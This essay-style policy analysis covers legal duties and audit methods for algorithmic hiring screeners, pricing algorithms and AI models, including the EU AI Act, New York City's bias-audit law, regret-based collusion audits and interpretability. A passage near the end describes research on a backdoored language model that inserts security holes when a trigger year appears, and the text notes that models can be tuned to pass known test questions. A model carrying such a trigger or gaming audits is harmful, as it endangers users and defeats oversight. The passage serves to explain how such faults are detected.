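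Racial bias often harms the employer much less than it harms the applicants. If a hundred good people apply for ten jobs, an employer that unfairly rejects twenty of them can still fill every post with someone good, but some of the twenty miss out on a job they would otherwise have got. The employer therefore has a self-interested reason to check how well the screener predicts who will stay, but very little reason to check whom it turns away.

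## Legal duties to inspect

An inspection duty can force an employer to run the check that it otherwise has little reason to run. An inspector only has to ask for the test report, whereas a prosecutor alleging willful blindness has to prove suspicion and avoidance. An employer that can't produce the report has broken the law, even if it never looked at its shortlists or suspected anything.

How well a duty to inspect works depends largely on its wording. A law can require a test without requiring anyone to act on the result, or it can cover so few systems and harms that an employer complies without learning anything useful.

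### Duties in the European Union

The AI Act, which the EU adopted in 2024, classes software that screens job applicants as high-risk. Most of the duties fall on the developer, who must manage the system's risks for as long as it is in use, examine the training data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and design the system to keep logs automatically. Developers may process sensitive data such as race, under strict conditions, if they can't detect bias without it, which makes privacy a weaker excuse for not testing. Developers of hiring software certify their own compliance, and no outsider has to check the system before it goes on sale.

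Deployers have lighter duties. The employer would have to monitor the screener in use, keep its logs for at least six months and report serious incidents. But the Act ties this monitoring to the developer's instructions, so if the instructions don't mention comparing rejection rates by race, the employer may not realise it should. Some deployers must also assess a system's effect on people's fundamental rights before using it, and send the results to a regulator. This duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and firms that use AI to judge creditworthiness or to price life and health insurance, but not ordinary private employers.

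These duties were set to start in August 2026. An amending law known as the Digital Omnibus postponed them to 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as hiring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU safety law already regulates.

Until then, the employer's main duty in Europe comes from data protection law. An organisation must carry out a data protection impact assessment before using personal data in a way that is likely to put people at high risk. The law expressly requires one for systematic automated evaluation of people that leads to decisions with significant effects on them, which fits the screener well. The employer must set out the risks to applicants and how it will reduce them, and review the assessment if the risks change, as they arguably did when the lopsided shortlists appeared. But the employer doesn't have to publish the assessment, and could write a plausible one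 without running the screener on test data.

The AI Act's duties for the most powerful general-purpose models have applied since August 2025. The Act presumes that a model poses a "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations. The developer must test such a model, partly by trying to make it misbehave, and must reduce the risks it finds and report serious incidents. The European Commission has been able to fine these developers since August 2026. If the vendor had built its screener on such a model, the developer's tests would probably provide no information about which applicants the screener rejects.

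Online platforms have had inspection duties for longer. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must assess every year how their services, including their recommendation algorithms, contribute to harms such as illegal sales and discrimination. The platform then pays an independent auditor to check its compliance.

The Commission has started to judge the quality of these assessments as well as whether they exist. In July 2025 it provisionally found that Temu, an online marketplace, had used general industry information instead of details of its own marketplace to assess the risk of illegal products. The Commission's mystery shoppers found that customers were very likely to find products that broke EU rules, including baby toys. In December 2025 it fined X, formerly Twitter, €120 million, partly for failing to give researchers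 access to public data, which lets outsiders find what a platform's own assessment leaves out.

### New York City's bias audits

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, closely fits the employer in the example. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) explains that an employer that uses an automated tool to screen candidates must hire an independent auditor every year to compare how the tool treats people of different sexes, races and ethnicities. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. The law doesn't require the tool to meet any standard in the audit. An employer could publish a report showing that its screener selects Black applicants at less than a twelfth of the rate for everyone else, and keep using it without breaking Local Law 144. But rejected applicants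 could use that report as strong evidence for a disparate impact claim.

*Null Compliance* (2024) reports a search for audits and notices from 391 employers in the law's first months. In October and November 2023, 155 students spent up to 30 minutes on each employer and found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. The employers were mostly companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rates may differ for other kinds of work.

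The evidence doesn't show that about 95% of these employers were breaking the law, because outsiders can't tell whether a missing report is a violation. The study's term for this is "null compliance". Some employers may not have used such tools, and others may have decided that theirs fell outside the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' questions, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Another employer posted an audit with a long disclaimer explaining why, in its opinion, it didn't need one.

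The published results were suspiciously good. Only nine of 386 impact ratios, which compare each group's selection rate with that of the most selected group, fell below the four-fifths threshold. In a companion study, though, auditors said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fail it. Several also had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. Interviews can't establish how often this happens, but there is a clear financial motive. *Null Compliance* reports that the fines come to at most $547,500 a year, while a discrimination case can cost far more. The real maximum is unclear because the law doesn't specify whether a violation is per tool, per job or per applicant. In the earlier cost example, the employer saved $1.1 million by not testing, about twice the $547,500 in fines.

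A longer search had similar results. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues, 2025) found 116 audits published up to early November 2024, covering about 2% of the Fortune 500. It cites an industry report that more than 98% of those companies use software to track applicants, though much of this software may fall outside the law. It also found employers and auditors replacing each year's report with the next at the same web address, which makes it hard to check whether a tool has improved.

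The city rarely checked either. In December 2025, the New York State Comptroller reported on two years of enforcement by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection and called the enforcement "ineffective". The department relied on complaints, but 75% of the Comptroller's test calls about hiring tools never reached it. Timko and Schmidt add in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one test caller was told to complain to the employer allegedly breaking the law. The department had found one problem when it reviewed 32 companies' audits, while the Comptroller's staff found at least 17 potential violations among the same companies.

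The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It agreed to adopt most of the recommendations, but Timko and Schmidt report that it declined to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about. The department repeated the employer's mistake, because a shortage of complaints tells it little when callers can't get through. *Null Compliance* partly defends the department on the grounds that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, but the Comptroller concluded that it was allowed to enforce the law proactively.

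Enforcement may now improve. WilmerHale's *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026) describes a new commissioner and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases. In October 2026 the department proposed a rule that would stop companies from escaping liability under the city's consumer protection laws by blaming their technology. The rule would not cover hiring, but it shows the department is less willing to accept software as an excuse.

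### State laws and bank guidance

Colorado initially went further than New York City. Its 2024 AI law would have required organisations to take reasonable care to prevent algorithmic discrimination and to assess the impact of high-risk systems, but the state replaced it in May 2026, before it took effect. DLA Piper's *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation* (2026) notes that the new law drops the duty to prevent discrimination, and Goodwin's *Colorado Enacts Law Repealing and Replacing Landmark Colorado AI Act* (2026) reports that it also drops the impact assessments. The remaining requirements are mainly notice, recordkeeping and human review, according to Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law*.

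Colorado's new AI law will take effect on 1 January 2027 unless a lawsuit by the AI company xAI delays it, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). The law will require employers to tell applicants about a screener that materially influences their decisions, but not to find out whom the screener rejects. Illinois employers must also disclose their use of AI in hiring, and since January 2026 they break the law if that use has a discriminatory effect, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026). This gives them a reason to test their screeners, but these rules don't require them to.

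California's privacy rules require businesses above a certain size to assess the risks of using automated technology for significant decisions such as hiring. A business that was already using such technology has until the end of 2027 to complete its first assessment. Businesses must review each assessment at least every three years and give the state's privacy agency a copy on request, but they don't have to publish it. The rules cover only technology that fully or substantially replaces human decision-making.

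Illinois Senate Bill 315, signed in July 2026, requires independent audits of companies that develop the most advanced AI models and earned more than $500 million in the previous year. According to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois joins growing state level effort to regulate frontier AI*, neither California nor New York has a comparable requirement. The audits begin in 2028, and only the state's attorney general can enforce the law. Penalties are up to $1 million for a first violation, about 0.2% of a year's revenue for a developer just above the threshold, and up to $3 million for later ones.

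*Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026) explains that the auditors check whether a developer has followed its own published plan for managing catastrophic risks, such as a model that escapes control and causes mass casualties. These audits can expose broken promises, but a developer that promises little can pass more easily. Biased hiring isn't a catastrophic risk under the statute, so the audits would not help the applicants in the example.

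American bank regulators, by contrast, give detailed advice on how to inspect a model but no longer expect banks to follow it. The Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued with two other agencies, replaced guidance from 2011. It recommends "effective challenge", which means critical examination of a model by experts who are independent enough to be objective and senior enough to get changes made. It also recommends validating vendors' models, even when the vendor keeps the code secret. This is good advice for the employer with the screener. But regulators won't criticise a bank just for ignoring it, though they can still act if poor management of a model leads to a violation of law or an unsafe practice.

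The agencies also define model risk as the potential for adverse financial consequences. A lending model that turns away many creditworthy Black borrowers may cost a bank very little, so it could seem low-risk. In the same announcement, *Model Risk Management* (2026), the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency withdrew its 1997 guidance on examining credit-scoring models, including an appendix on compliance with the law.

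| Rules | Who looks, and at what | How often | Who sees the result | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Developers examine risks and data; deployers monitor use | Continuously | Regulators on request | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
| EU AI Act, models with systemic risk | Developers test the model | Throughout its life | European Commission | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover |
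| Digital Services Act | Large platforms and their auditors examine the service | Yearly | Regulators, and the public in edited form | 6% of worldwide turnover |
| EU data protection law | Organisations assess high-risk uses of personal data | Before use, and when risks change | Regulators on request | €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover |
| New York City Local Law 144 | Independent auditors compare results by sex, race and ethnicity | Yearly | The public, in summary | $1,500 per violation per day |
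| California privacy rules | Businesses assess automated decisions | Before use, then at least every three years | Privacy agency on request | About $8,000 per intentional violation |
| Illinois Senate Bill 315 | Independent auditors check developers against their own plans | Yearly from 2028 | The plans are public | $3 million for a repeat violation |
| US bank guidance | Banks, mainly those with over $30 billion in assets, validate models | Depends on the model | The bank and its examiners | None |

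### Ways around a duty

An employer can sometimes avoid a duty to inspect by changing how it describes its hiring process. Local Law 144 covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule other conclusions. Suppose an employer chooses whom to interview by giving the screener 60% of the weight and a recruiter's reading of the cover letter 40%. The employer needs an audit. If it changes the weights to 50% each, it may not need one, although the screener could still be the main reason that Black applicants don't get interviews. *Null Compliance* points out that two employers can therefore use identical models but owe their applicants different protection.

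The employer also makes this judgement itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. That gives its lawyers an incentive to find that the law doesn't apply. But if the head of recruitment saw the shortlists and then lowered the screener's weight to escape an audit, the change would be evidence of willful blindness.

The AI Act limits this kind of discretion better. A developer may decide that a system on the high-risk list isn't high-risk because it does only a narrow or preparatory task, but must document its reasons. The developer can't use this exemption for a system that profiles people, such as a screener that predicts how long they will stay.

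Definitions can also leave out whole kinds of system. The new bank guidance excludes generative AI, AI agents and simple arithmetic. A calculation as crude as Robodebt's income averaging would therefore not count as a model, although it did enormous harm. The agencies still expect banks to have suitable controls for whatever the guidance leaves out. Mondaq's *Navigating New York City's Law On Use Of AI In Hiring* notes that Local Law 144 doesn't cover decisions about pay or dismissal, or tools that look for candidates before they apply. If a tool shows job advertisements mostly to white people, the employer may get few Black applicants even if its screening tool is fair.

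An audit that the law requires may still examine too little. Local Law 144 doesn't require a comparison by age or disability, so an audit could find no problem with a screener that rejected nearly everyone over 40. An overall comparison can also hide disparities at individual stages of hiring. *Applied and Filtered* (2026) examined a public employment agency in Barcelona, where women made up 51.5% of those registered and 49.8% of those hired, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. An audit of the kind New York requires would have ended with that comparison. By following people through the whole process, the researchers found five disparities that the overall figures concealed. In shortlisting for full-time jobs, for instance, one group's rate was only 0.758 times the other's.

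Whoever has the duty may also be unable to carry it out properly. New York City places the duty on employers because they are within its jurisdiction and many vendors are not, but the vendors hold the code and training data. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how they get access to a tool, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. An employer that wants a favourable report can look for an auditor who will make these choices in its favour.

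### Protecting organisations that test

American credit law makes it safer for lenders to look for discrimination by letting them keep some of the results private. Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, neither applicants nor regulators can use the results of a qualifying self-test against the lender. A bank might, for example, send Black and white people with similar invented finances to its branches and compare how staff treat them. If the test shows that discrimination probably occurred, the bank keeps this privilege only if it acts to correct the discrimination. It also loses the privilege if it chooses to disclose the results or relies on them in its defence.

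The privilege suits tests of loan officers better than tests of software. It covers only tests that produce information the lender could not get from its own application files. Running invented applications through a model might qualify, but comparing the model's scores across existing files would not, even though this is the cheapest way to find out whether the model is biased. The test must also be voluntary, so a law that required testing would remove the protection unless it created a new one. Title VII has no equivalent privilege for employers.

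A rejected borrower could lose her case because the report that would prove it is privileged. The privilege harms her only if the bank would have tested without it. If the bank tested only because of the privilege, she loses no evidence she would otherwise have had, and she may at least benefit from the correction. Banks could also abuse the privilege by publicising good results and keeping bad ones private, much as some employers in New York City seem to have done without any privilege.

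A legislature can instead give organisations a defence that they can use only by revealing their tests. Colorado's 2024 law would have had courts presume, unless shown otherwise, that a deployer took reasonable care if it complied with duties such as assessing a system's impact. This would have rewarded an employer for completing even a superficial assessment. California's employment rules are better designed because a court in a discrimination case can consider whether the employer tested for bias, how good and how recent the tests were, what they showed and what the employer did about it. An employer that recently found a fault and replaced its screening tool is in a much stronger position than one that filed the report and kept using the tool. Not testing at all can also count against an employer. However, employers cannot know in advance how much testing will be enough.

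### The case against broad duties

Small employers pay more per hire for inspection than large employers do. If an audit costs $20,000, an employer that hires 5,000 people a year pays $4 per hire, while one that hires five pays $4,000. The small employer may also have too few applicants for the audit to reveal anything except an extreme bias. It might sensibly go back to reading applications itself, and no law requires it to measure its own biases when it does. Local Law 144 reduces this problem by letting employers that use the same vendor's model pool their data, provided that each contributes its own. However, pooling can hide a local bias. A screener that favours people who live near the office could do serious harm in one segregated city but barely change the average across all employers.

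Cost was also a central objection in Colorado. Taft's *Colorado Act Legislation* reports that many in the technology industry feared the 2024 law would drive companies to avoid the state. They had an interest in the outcome, and their prediction was never tested because Colorado repealed the law before it took effect. Opponents of state laws also object to having fifty different sets of rules. Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026) reports that in March 2026 the White House recommended that Congress override unduly burdensome state AI laws while letting states keep their powers to protect consumers.

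Another objection is that inspection turns into paperwork. An organisation that has to produce a document every year will learn to do so with little effort, and other people may take the document as proof that the system is fair. Gerchick and colleagues quote news coverage from 2023 that described Local Law 144 as making companies prove their software "isn't sexist or racist", though the audits it requires can't prove this. A narrow audit could leave applicants worse off than no audit would. If the head of recruitment reads a clean report and sincerely stops worrying, she no longer has the suspicion that willful blindness requires. A regulator can reduce this risk by examining the quality of tests, as the Commission did with Temu, but it needs expert staff to do so.

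Legislators may also set a standard before anyone knows what a good test looks like. Bank regulators gave this kind of reason for leaving out generative AI and agents, which they called "novel and rapidly evolving". They plan to ask for public comment before going further. The EU postponed its high-risk duties partly because the technical standards that developers would follow were not ready. In *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), whose company sells software for New York's audits, want other cities and states to address the law's limitations before copying it.

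This is a good reason to be cautious about detailed rules for testing general-purpose models, since a test useful this year may be useless next year. But it hardly justifies letting an employer avoid comparing how many Black and white applicants its screener rejects. American employers were making that comparison for pencil-and-paper tests in the 1970s, and it works the same way whatever software produced the scores.

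## Audits of what a system does

An audit is a structured test of a system against a stated criterion. An employer that compares its interview rates by race has done part of one. In a full audit, someone sets the question, obtains the data, chooses a measure, runs the test, reports the result, repairs any fault and tests again. An employer can complete all these steps without learning what its screening system does.

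### Fixing the question and getting the data

A good audit question names a harm and the people who might suffer it, such as whether the screener selected Black applicants less often than white applicants in the past six months, by more than chance would explain. "Is the screener fair?" is too vague, because almost any result could count as a yes. Ema, Sato and colleagues (2023), in *Advancing AI Audits for Enhanced AI Governance*, use the term "proof proposition" for the claim an audit is meant to check. They want the parties to agree in advance on this claim, on which parts of the system the audit covers and on when it takes place. Raji, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *Outsider Oversight*, suggest taking the question from existing law where possible, for example by asking whether an advertising platform breaks a particular provision of the Fair Housing Act.

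An employer that would rather not know can choose a question with a safe answer. It might ask how accurately the screener predicts retention, or have the auditor review its fairness policy but not its shortlists. Even a conscientious tester can leave out the important question. Raji and colleagues report that a US government agency regularly tested facial recognition software for years without comparing its accuracy across demographic groups, so it missed that the software was up to 100 times more likely to misidentify Asian and African American people than white men.

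To answer the question about interviews, the auditor needs a record of every applicant's race and what happened to the application. If the employer hands over only the applicants who passed an initial online questionnaire, the auditor can't see whom the questionnaire turned away. Raji and colleagues cite an analysis of PricewaterhouseCoopers inspections that missed several major violations, partly because managers had screened the information and interviews beforehand. In another study, patients at 205 English hospitals found them cleaner during periods when inspections took place. An auditor of the screener can guard against both problems by taking records directly from the hiring system for dates the employer did not know in advance.

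### The size of a gap and the role of chance

Suppose a screener scores 1,000 white and 1,000 Black applicants, and selects 30% of the white applicants and 21% of the Black applicants for interview. Dividing 21 by 30 gives a ratio of 0.70, which is below the four-fifths rule of thumb. The ratio measures the size of the gap but doesn't show whether chance could have produced it.

For that, the auditor can calculate a z-score, which divides the gap by the amount it would typically vary by chance if the screener selected both groups at the same underlying rate. The overall selection rate here is 25.5%, so the calculation is:

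z = (0.30 − 0.21) / √(0.255 × 0.745 × (1/1000 + 1/1000)) = 0.09 / 0.0195 ≈ 4.6

By convention, a z-score above about 2 is statistically significant, because chance alone would produce a gap that large in either direction only about one time in 20. It would produce a z-score of 4.6 about four times in a million.

With only 100 applicants in each group and the same selection rates, the ratio is still 0.70, but the z-score falls to about 1.5. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about one time in seven. The employer can truthfully say that its audit found no statistically significant difference, but this is very weak evidence that the screener treats the two groups alike. If the screener's true selection rates were 30% and 21%, an audit of this size would find a significant gap only about three times in ten.

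Large employers can get the same result by auditing each department separately. If the 2,000 applicants are spread evenly over ten departments, each audit covers only 100 people in each group. If each group's rate is the same in every department, the employer gets ten reports of no significant difference, although the combined data give a z-score of 4.6.

With very large samples, the z-score can mislead in the opposite way. If a screener selects 30% of 100,000 white applicants and 29.4% of 100,000 Black applicants, the z-score is 2.9, but the gap is small, with a ratio of 0.98. An employer that chooses its measure after seeing the data can cite a low z-score when it has few applicants and a ratio near 1 when it has many. To prevent this, the auditor should commit before the test to reporting both measures and to a minimum number of applicants. If there are too few applicants, the auditor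 should report that the test was inconclusive.

### Reporting, repairing and retesting

An employer can mislead readers with a report that contains nothing false. If the report gives the ratio as 0.70 but omits the number of applicants, readers can't tell whether that is strong evidence of a problem or could easily be luck. A report can also mislead by leaving out everyone who declined to state their race without saying how many people that was.

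An employer can also stop repairs too early. Suppose the vendor removes the distance between home and office from the model. In the next test, again with 1,000 applicants in each group and 510 interviews, 283 white and 227 Black applicants get interviews. Black applicants have gained only 17 interviews, but the ratio is now 0.80 and the screener passes the four-fifths rule. The z-score is still 2.9. An employer that only wanted to pass will stop here, even though removing the bias would mean looking for other factors that track race.

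The retest should use new applicants, because engineers who adjust a model until it looks fair on one set of people may have made it fair only for that set. It also has to be repeated, because, as Ema and colleagues point out, developers regularly retrain AI systems after launch. Last year's clean report may describe a model nobody uses any more.

### Auditing the target

The tests described so far examine outcomes, meaning who gets an interview. An auditor can also compare the system's target, meaning what it ranks people by, with what the organisation says it wants.

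Suppose the employer says it wants good staff. The auditor takes 400 people hired before the employer bought the screener, runs their old applications through it and divides the hires into high and low scorers. 70% of the high scorers stayed two years, compared with 50% of the low scorers, but supervisors rated 40% of each group as strong performers. The screener predicts retention, as the vendor promised, but it doesn't help the employer find good staff. An outcome audit might not reveal this, because a screener can be equally useless for Black and white applicants.

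The auditor should also compare Black and white employees with the same score, as the researchers did with patients in the health algorithm study. If the Black employees are better at the job, the screener is undervaluing Black applicants. Supervisors' ratings may be biased, so a second measure, such as sales or error rates, would help. An employer can make the audit worthless by defining a good employee as one who stays two years, because the audit will then confirm only that the screener predicts what it was trained to predict.

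An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. Once it relies on an automated screener, it stops hiring low scorers, so it stops collecting the evidence that could show the screener was wrong about them. It could solve this by interviewing a few low scorers at random and hiring the good ones. Otherwise, it can claim indefinitely that it has no evidence of the screener rejecting good applicants.

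### Pricing algorithms and regret

Auditors of pricing software face the same difficulty, since a seller sees how many people buy at the price it charges but not how many would have bought at another. In simulations, some pricing algorithms have learned to keep prices above the competitive level without the sellers communicating. American courts currently require an express agreement before they treat high prices as illegal collusion, so a seller whose software does this may not be liable. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion* (Hartline, Long and Zhang, 2024) proposes an audit that doesn't depend on finding an agreement. The auditor checks whether each seller charged the prices most profitable for it, given what its rivals were doing.

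The audit measures regret, which is how much more a seller would have earned with different prices. The paper's example, scaled up to dollars, could describe two hotels. The value each guest places on a room at each hotel is equally likely to be any amount from $0 to $100, and the guest books whichever room is the better deal, or neither. A room costs the first hotel $10 to provide and the second $20. If the hotels compete, they charge about $50 and $55. If they charge $60 and $65 instead, both earn more, and the first hotel's average profit per potential guest rises from $15.95 to $16.94. But if the second hotel stays at $65, the first could earn $17.55 by going back to $50. Its regret is the difference, 61 cents per potential guest.

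A hotel that was competing would take the extra 61 cents. One that keeps passing it up may be holding its price high because it expects its rival to do the same. Low regret means that a seller is already responding to the market about as profitably as it can, so it is meant to show that the seller is competing.

Hartline and colleagues use a demanding version called calibrated regret. For each price that the seller charged, the auditor works out whether some other price would have earned more on the same occasions:

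calibrated regret = the maximum over σ of (1/T) × Σ [uₜ(σ(pₜ)) − uₜ(pₜ)]

Here pₜ is the price in round t, T is the number of rounds, and uₜ(p) is the profit the seller would have made in round t by charging p. The rule σ replaces each price with another, for example by charging $50 whenever the seller charged $60.

A weaker version of the test compares the seller's profit only with what it would have earned from the best single price. A colluding hotel can pass this version if it can recognise guests who won't pay much. It charges them $30 and everyone else $66, as its rival does. This earns more than any single price, so the hotel has no regret under the weaker test. It does have regret under the calibrated test, because it would have earned more by charging $60 whenever it charged $66. *Domination-Avoiding Learning Agents Cannot Collude* (2026) reports that two standard algorithms meeting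 the weaker requirement settled on competitive prices in simulations, but it also proves that the requirement is compatible with arbitrarily high collusive prices.

The auditor can estimate what other prices would have earned only if the seller occasionally tries them. The seller's software picks prices at random, giving each some chance, and logs the price, the sales and the probabilities. If the software charges $50 only 1% of the time, the auditor counts each sale at $50 a hundred times to make up for the rounds in which it charged something else.

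Some sellers have good reasons never to try certain prices. *Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion, Refined* (Hartline, Wang and Zhang, 2025) allows these sellers to pass, but where their data are missing it assumes the highest regret that the records allow. It also adds a margin of error that grows when there are fewer data, so a seller with poor records tends to fail. In hiring, others must show that the gap between groups is large, so an employer with only 100 applicants in each group tends to pass. A regulator could instead require employers to show that any gap is small, though this would be hard on small employers.

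The pricing audit can also require a huge amount of data. With ten price levels, each used at least 1% of the time, and a regret threshold of 1% of the highest price, the formula gives about 170 billion rounds for 95% confidence. That many rounds would guarantee this confidence even in the worst case, and the 2025 simulation used only a million, but Hartline and colleagues accept that the method is best suited to online markets with very frequent sales.

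Low regret doesn't show that a price is competitive if the auditor doesn't know the seller's costs. If a room costs the first hotel $30 instead of $10, $60 is a sensible price and the regret disappears. This problem arose in the 2025 simulation, where algorithms that had been given their true costs still arrived at high prices. On the same dollar scale, one seller's estimated regret was about $1.20 per round at its true cost of $10 but only 30 cents at an assumed cost of $30. An auditor who thought $30 plausible and allowed up to 60 cents of regret would have passed it. The auditor can address this by investigating what the seller's costs could reasonably be. A seller can also pass by ignoring information that would have led it to charge less.

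High regret doesn't prove collusion. *The Economics of No-regret Learning Algorithms* (2026) notes that a test for high regret catches both sellers whose algorithms make statistical mistakes and sellers whose algorithms have learned to collude. Hartline and colleagues would prohibit both kinds of algorithm, on the grounds that good ones are easy to obtain. Under that rule, a seller that failed the test would be in violation whether or not it knew what its software was doing.

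Some legislators would prefer to ban pricing algorithms from exchanging any information. Hartline, Wang and Zhang (2026), in *The Computable but Not Learnable Information-Value-Free Equilibria and Regulation of Algorithmic Collusion*, argue that such a ban would also rule out competitive algorithms, because software that learns to respond well to a market necessarily generates useful information.

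### How much access an auditor needs

An auditor can compare interview rates or calculate regret without seeing inside the software. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, argue that serious audits need more than this. They call access to outputs alone "black-box" access. "White-box" access covers the model's inner workings, and "outside-the-box" access covers the documents, training data and internal test results that surround it. Each would let an auditor find out different things about the screener:

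| Access | What the auditor can do | What can stay hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Outputs only | Compare decisions by race; submit invented applications that differ in one detail | Why the scores differ; faults that appear only with applications nobody tried |
| Documents and data | Discover that the old records counted long parental leave as leaving; read the vendor's own test results | How far the trained model relies on the mistake |
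| The model itself | Measure how much weight it gives to distance from the office | Where the training records came from; how recruiters use the scores |

Casper and colleagues object to output tests mainly because a system can receive far more inputs than anyone can try, so the result depends on which ones the auditor picks. A model can also pass a simple statistical test for discrimination even if its reasoning is biased. A developer who knows the test questions can change the model's answers to them without changing the rest of the model. Output tests that find a fault also seldom show how to fix it.

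*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, published later the same year, is more positive about output tests. It treats output access as the minimum for an informative audit, and notes that the results faithfully reflect how the system behaves and that such access carries fewer risks than stronger forms. Hartline and colleagues (2024) are sceptical of reading code, because it reveals little about how a neural network will behave. They are also sceptical of simulated tests, because a company can hide bad behaviour from testers, as in the Volkswagen emissions scandal. They therefore use records from a system's real use.

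I think how much access an auditor needs depends on the question. A complete record of real decisions is enough to show whether the screener has rejected Black applicants more often. An auditor needs more access to find the cause, check a repair, or predict how the screener will treat applicants unlike those it has already scored. Casper and colleagues' argument is strongest for general-purpose models, which people can ask almost anything. Sometimes an auditor needs records from several organisations. Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue in *Collusion with Competitive Marginals* that some coordination between bidders cannot be detected from any single bidder's prices.

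Vendors often object that deeper access would expose their trade secrets. Casper and colleagues reply that auditors can run tests on the vendor's own servers without being able to copy the model, or work at its offices under confidentiality agreements. On-site inspection has a precedent in the nuclear industry, where the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit facilities. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to state what access they had, since a clean result means much less if the auditor saw only a few outputs.

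### Who chooses and pays the auditor

An auditor with full access may still have reasons to be lenient. Raji and colleagues collected evidence about this from other industries. In a two-year randomised trial, environmental auditors reported more accurately when a central pool paid them than when the firms they inspected did. Drivers who can choose their car inspectors tend to choose lenient ones. A study of nearly 17,000 supplier audits found that auditors were more lenient with firms they had inspected before. Auditors who hope to sell a client other services also tend to produce more favourable results.

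Raji and colleagues suggest that a regulator or accreditation body should choose the auditors, or that a central fund should pay them. They also propose an oversight board, like the one that has supervised the auditors of American public companies since the Enron scandal. Such a board could require auditors to rotate between clients, although the evidence on rotation is mixed because a new auditor has to learn how the client works.

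Making auditors liable for careless work would help, but perhaps not enough. Suppose an auditor earns $20,000 a year from an employer and expects to keep the contract for five years unless it reports that the screener is biased. Reporting bias would cost it $100,000. If an auditor had to pay $1 million for carelessly missing a fault, but only one such failure in 20 came to light, passing a biased screener would cost it $50,000 on average, so it would still be better off doing so. Raising the payment above $2 million would reverse this, but might also drive small auditors out of business or encourage them to accept only narrow questions. If a central fund paid the fee whatever the result, the auditor would not lose income by reporting bias.

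Companies may threaten outsiders who investigate their systems without permission. Facebook sent a cease-and-desist order to New York University researchers who were studying how it delivers advertisements, and the facial recognition company Clearview AI subpoenaed civil society groups. Raji and colleagues list legal protection for auditors among the questions a good audit system has to settle.

Audits of two companies that sell hiring software show how an audit can reassure people without giving them much information. Pymetrics helped to decide what questions its auditors would ask, in what the auditors called a "cooperative audit". HireVue commissioned an audit, controlled its scope and handled the publicity, and anyone who wanted to read the report had to sign a non-disclosure agreement. The findings may well have been accurate, but outsiders could not easily check what the auditors had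 left out.

Companies can also use a sound method to give a broader impression than it justifies. Clearview AI claimed to be "100% accurate across all demographic groups" according to a method used by the American Civil Liberties Union. That claim has no bearing on whether it had obtained its photographs of people's faces lawfully, which was the subject of several legal actions against it. If a vendor advertises that its screener has passed an audit, an employer should ask for the full report and check whether the auditor compared the screener's scores with how well people did the job.

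## Looking inside a model for what it pursues

Testing a model's outputs shows how it handles the cases tested. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) points out that two models can give the same answers in all of those cases while working differently inside, and then give different answers in the next one. It describes an experiment in which researchers trained a language model to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, and to insert security holes when it gave the year as 2024. A tester who tried only 2023 would have found nothing wrong. Further safety training did not remove the behaviour, but a simple statistical test on numbers inside the model could detect the trigger almost perfectly.

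A screener could learn a trigger like this by accident. It might mark down anyone who mentions a particular church, and the employer could run audits for years without receiving such an application. Interpretability researchers try to discover what a model has learned by examining its internal workings, without having to guess which application would set off the trigger.

### Dividing a score among its causes

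For a simple screener, the usual method is feature attribution, which divides a score among the facts that produced it. Suppose the screener starts every applicant at 80 points, subtracts 2 for each mile between home and office, and adds 3 for each year in the last job. An applicant who lives 15 miles away and spent two years in her last job scores 56. The average applicant, at 5 miles and four years, scores 82. Distance accounts for 20 points of the 26-point gap and job history for 6. If distance is the largest factor for many rejected applicants, the employer has learned that living far away is a major reason for rejection and can check whether distance correlates with race in its city.

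The answer depends on whom the applicant is compared with. The average person the employer hired last year lives 14 miles away, spent eight years in the previous job and scores 76. Compared with that person, the same applicant loses 2 points for distance and 18 for job history. Both explanations are correct, but an employer that would rather not discuss where people live can give the second.

A different problem arises when facts affect a score only in combination. Suppose another screener deducts 20 points from applicants who both live far away and have no car. Moving house would restore all 20 points, and so would buying a car. A method that changes one fact at a time therefore attributes 20 points to each, which adds up to 40, twice the actual deduction. A method that makes the parts add up to the actual deduction can attribute 10 points to each, but then neither figure shows what would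 happen if that fact changed.

*Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cites a proof that no method can have every property people would intuitively want. It also cites a comparison of six methods in which the typical correlation between their rankings was below 0.5, where 1 would mean identical rankings. The methods often measure different quantities, which makes much of this disagreement less alarming, but users still have to decide which to believe. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), 21 of 25 practitioners said they had often run into conflicting explanations of the same prediction.

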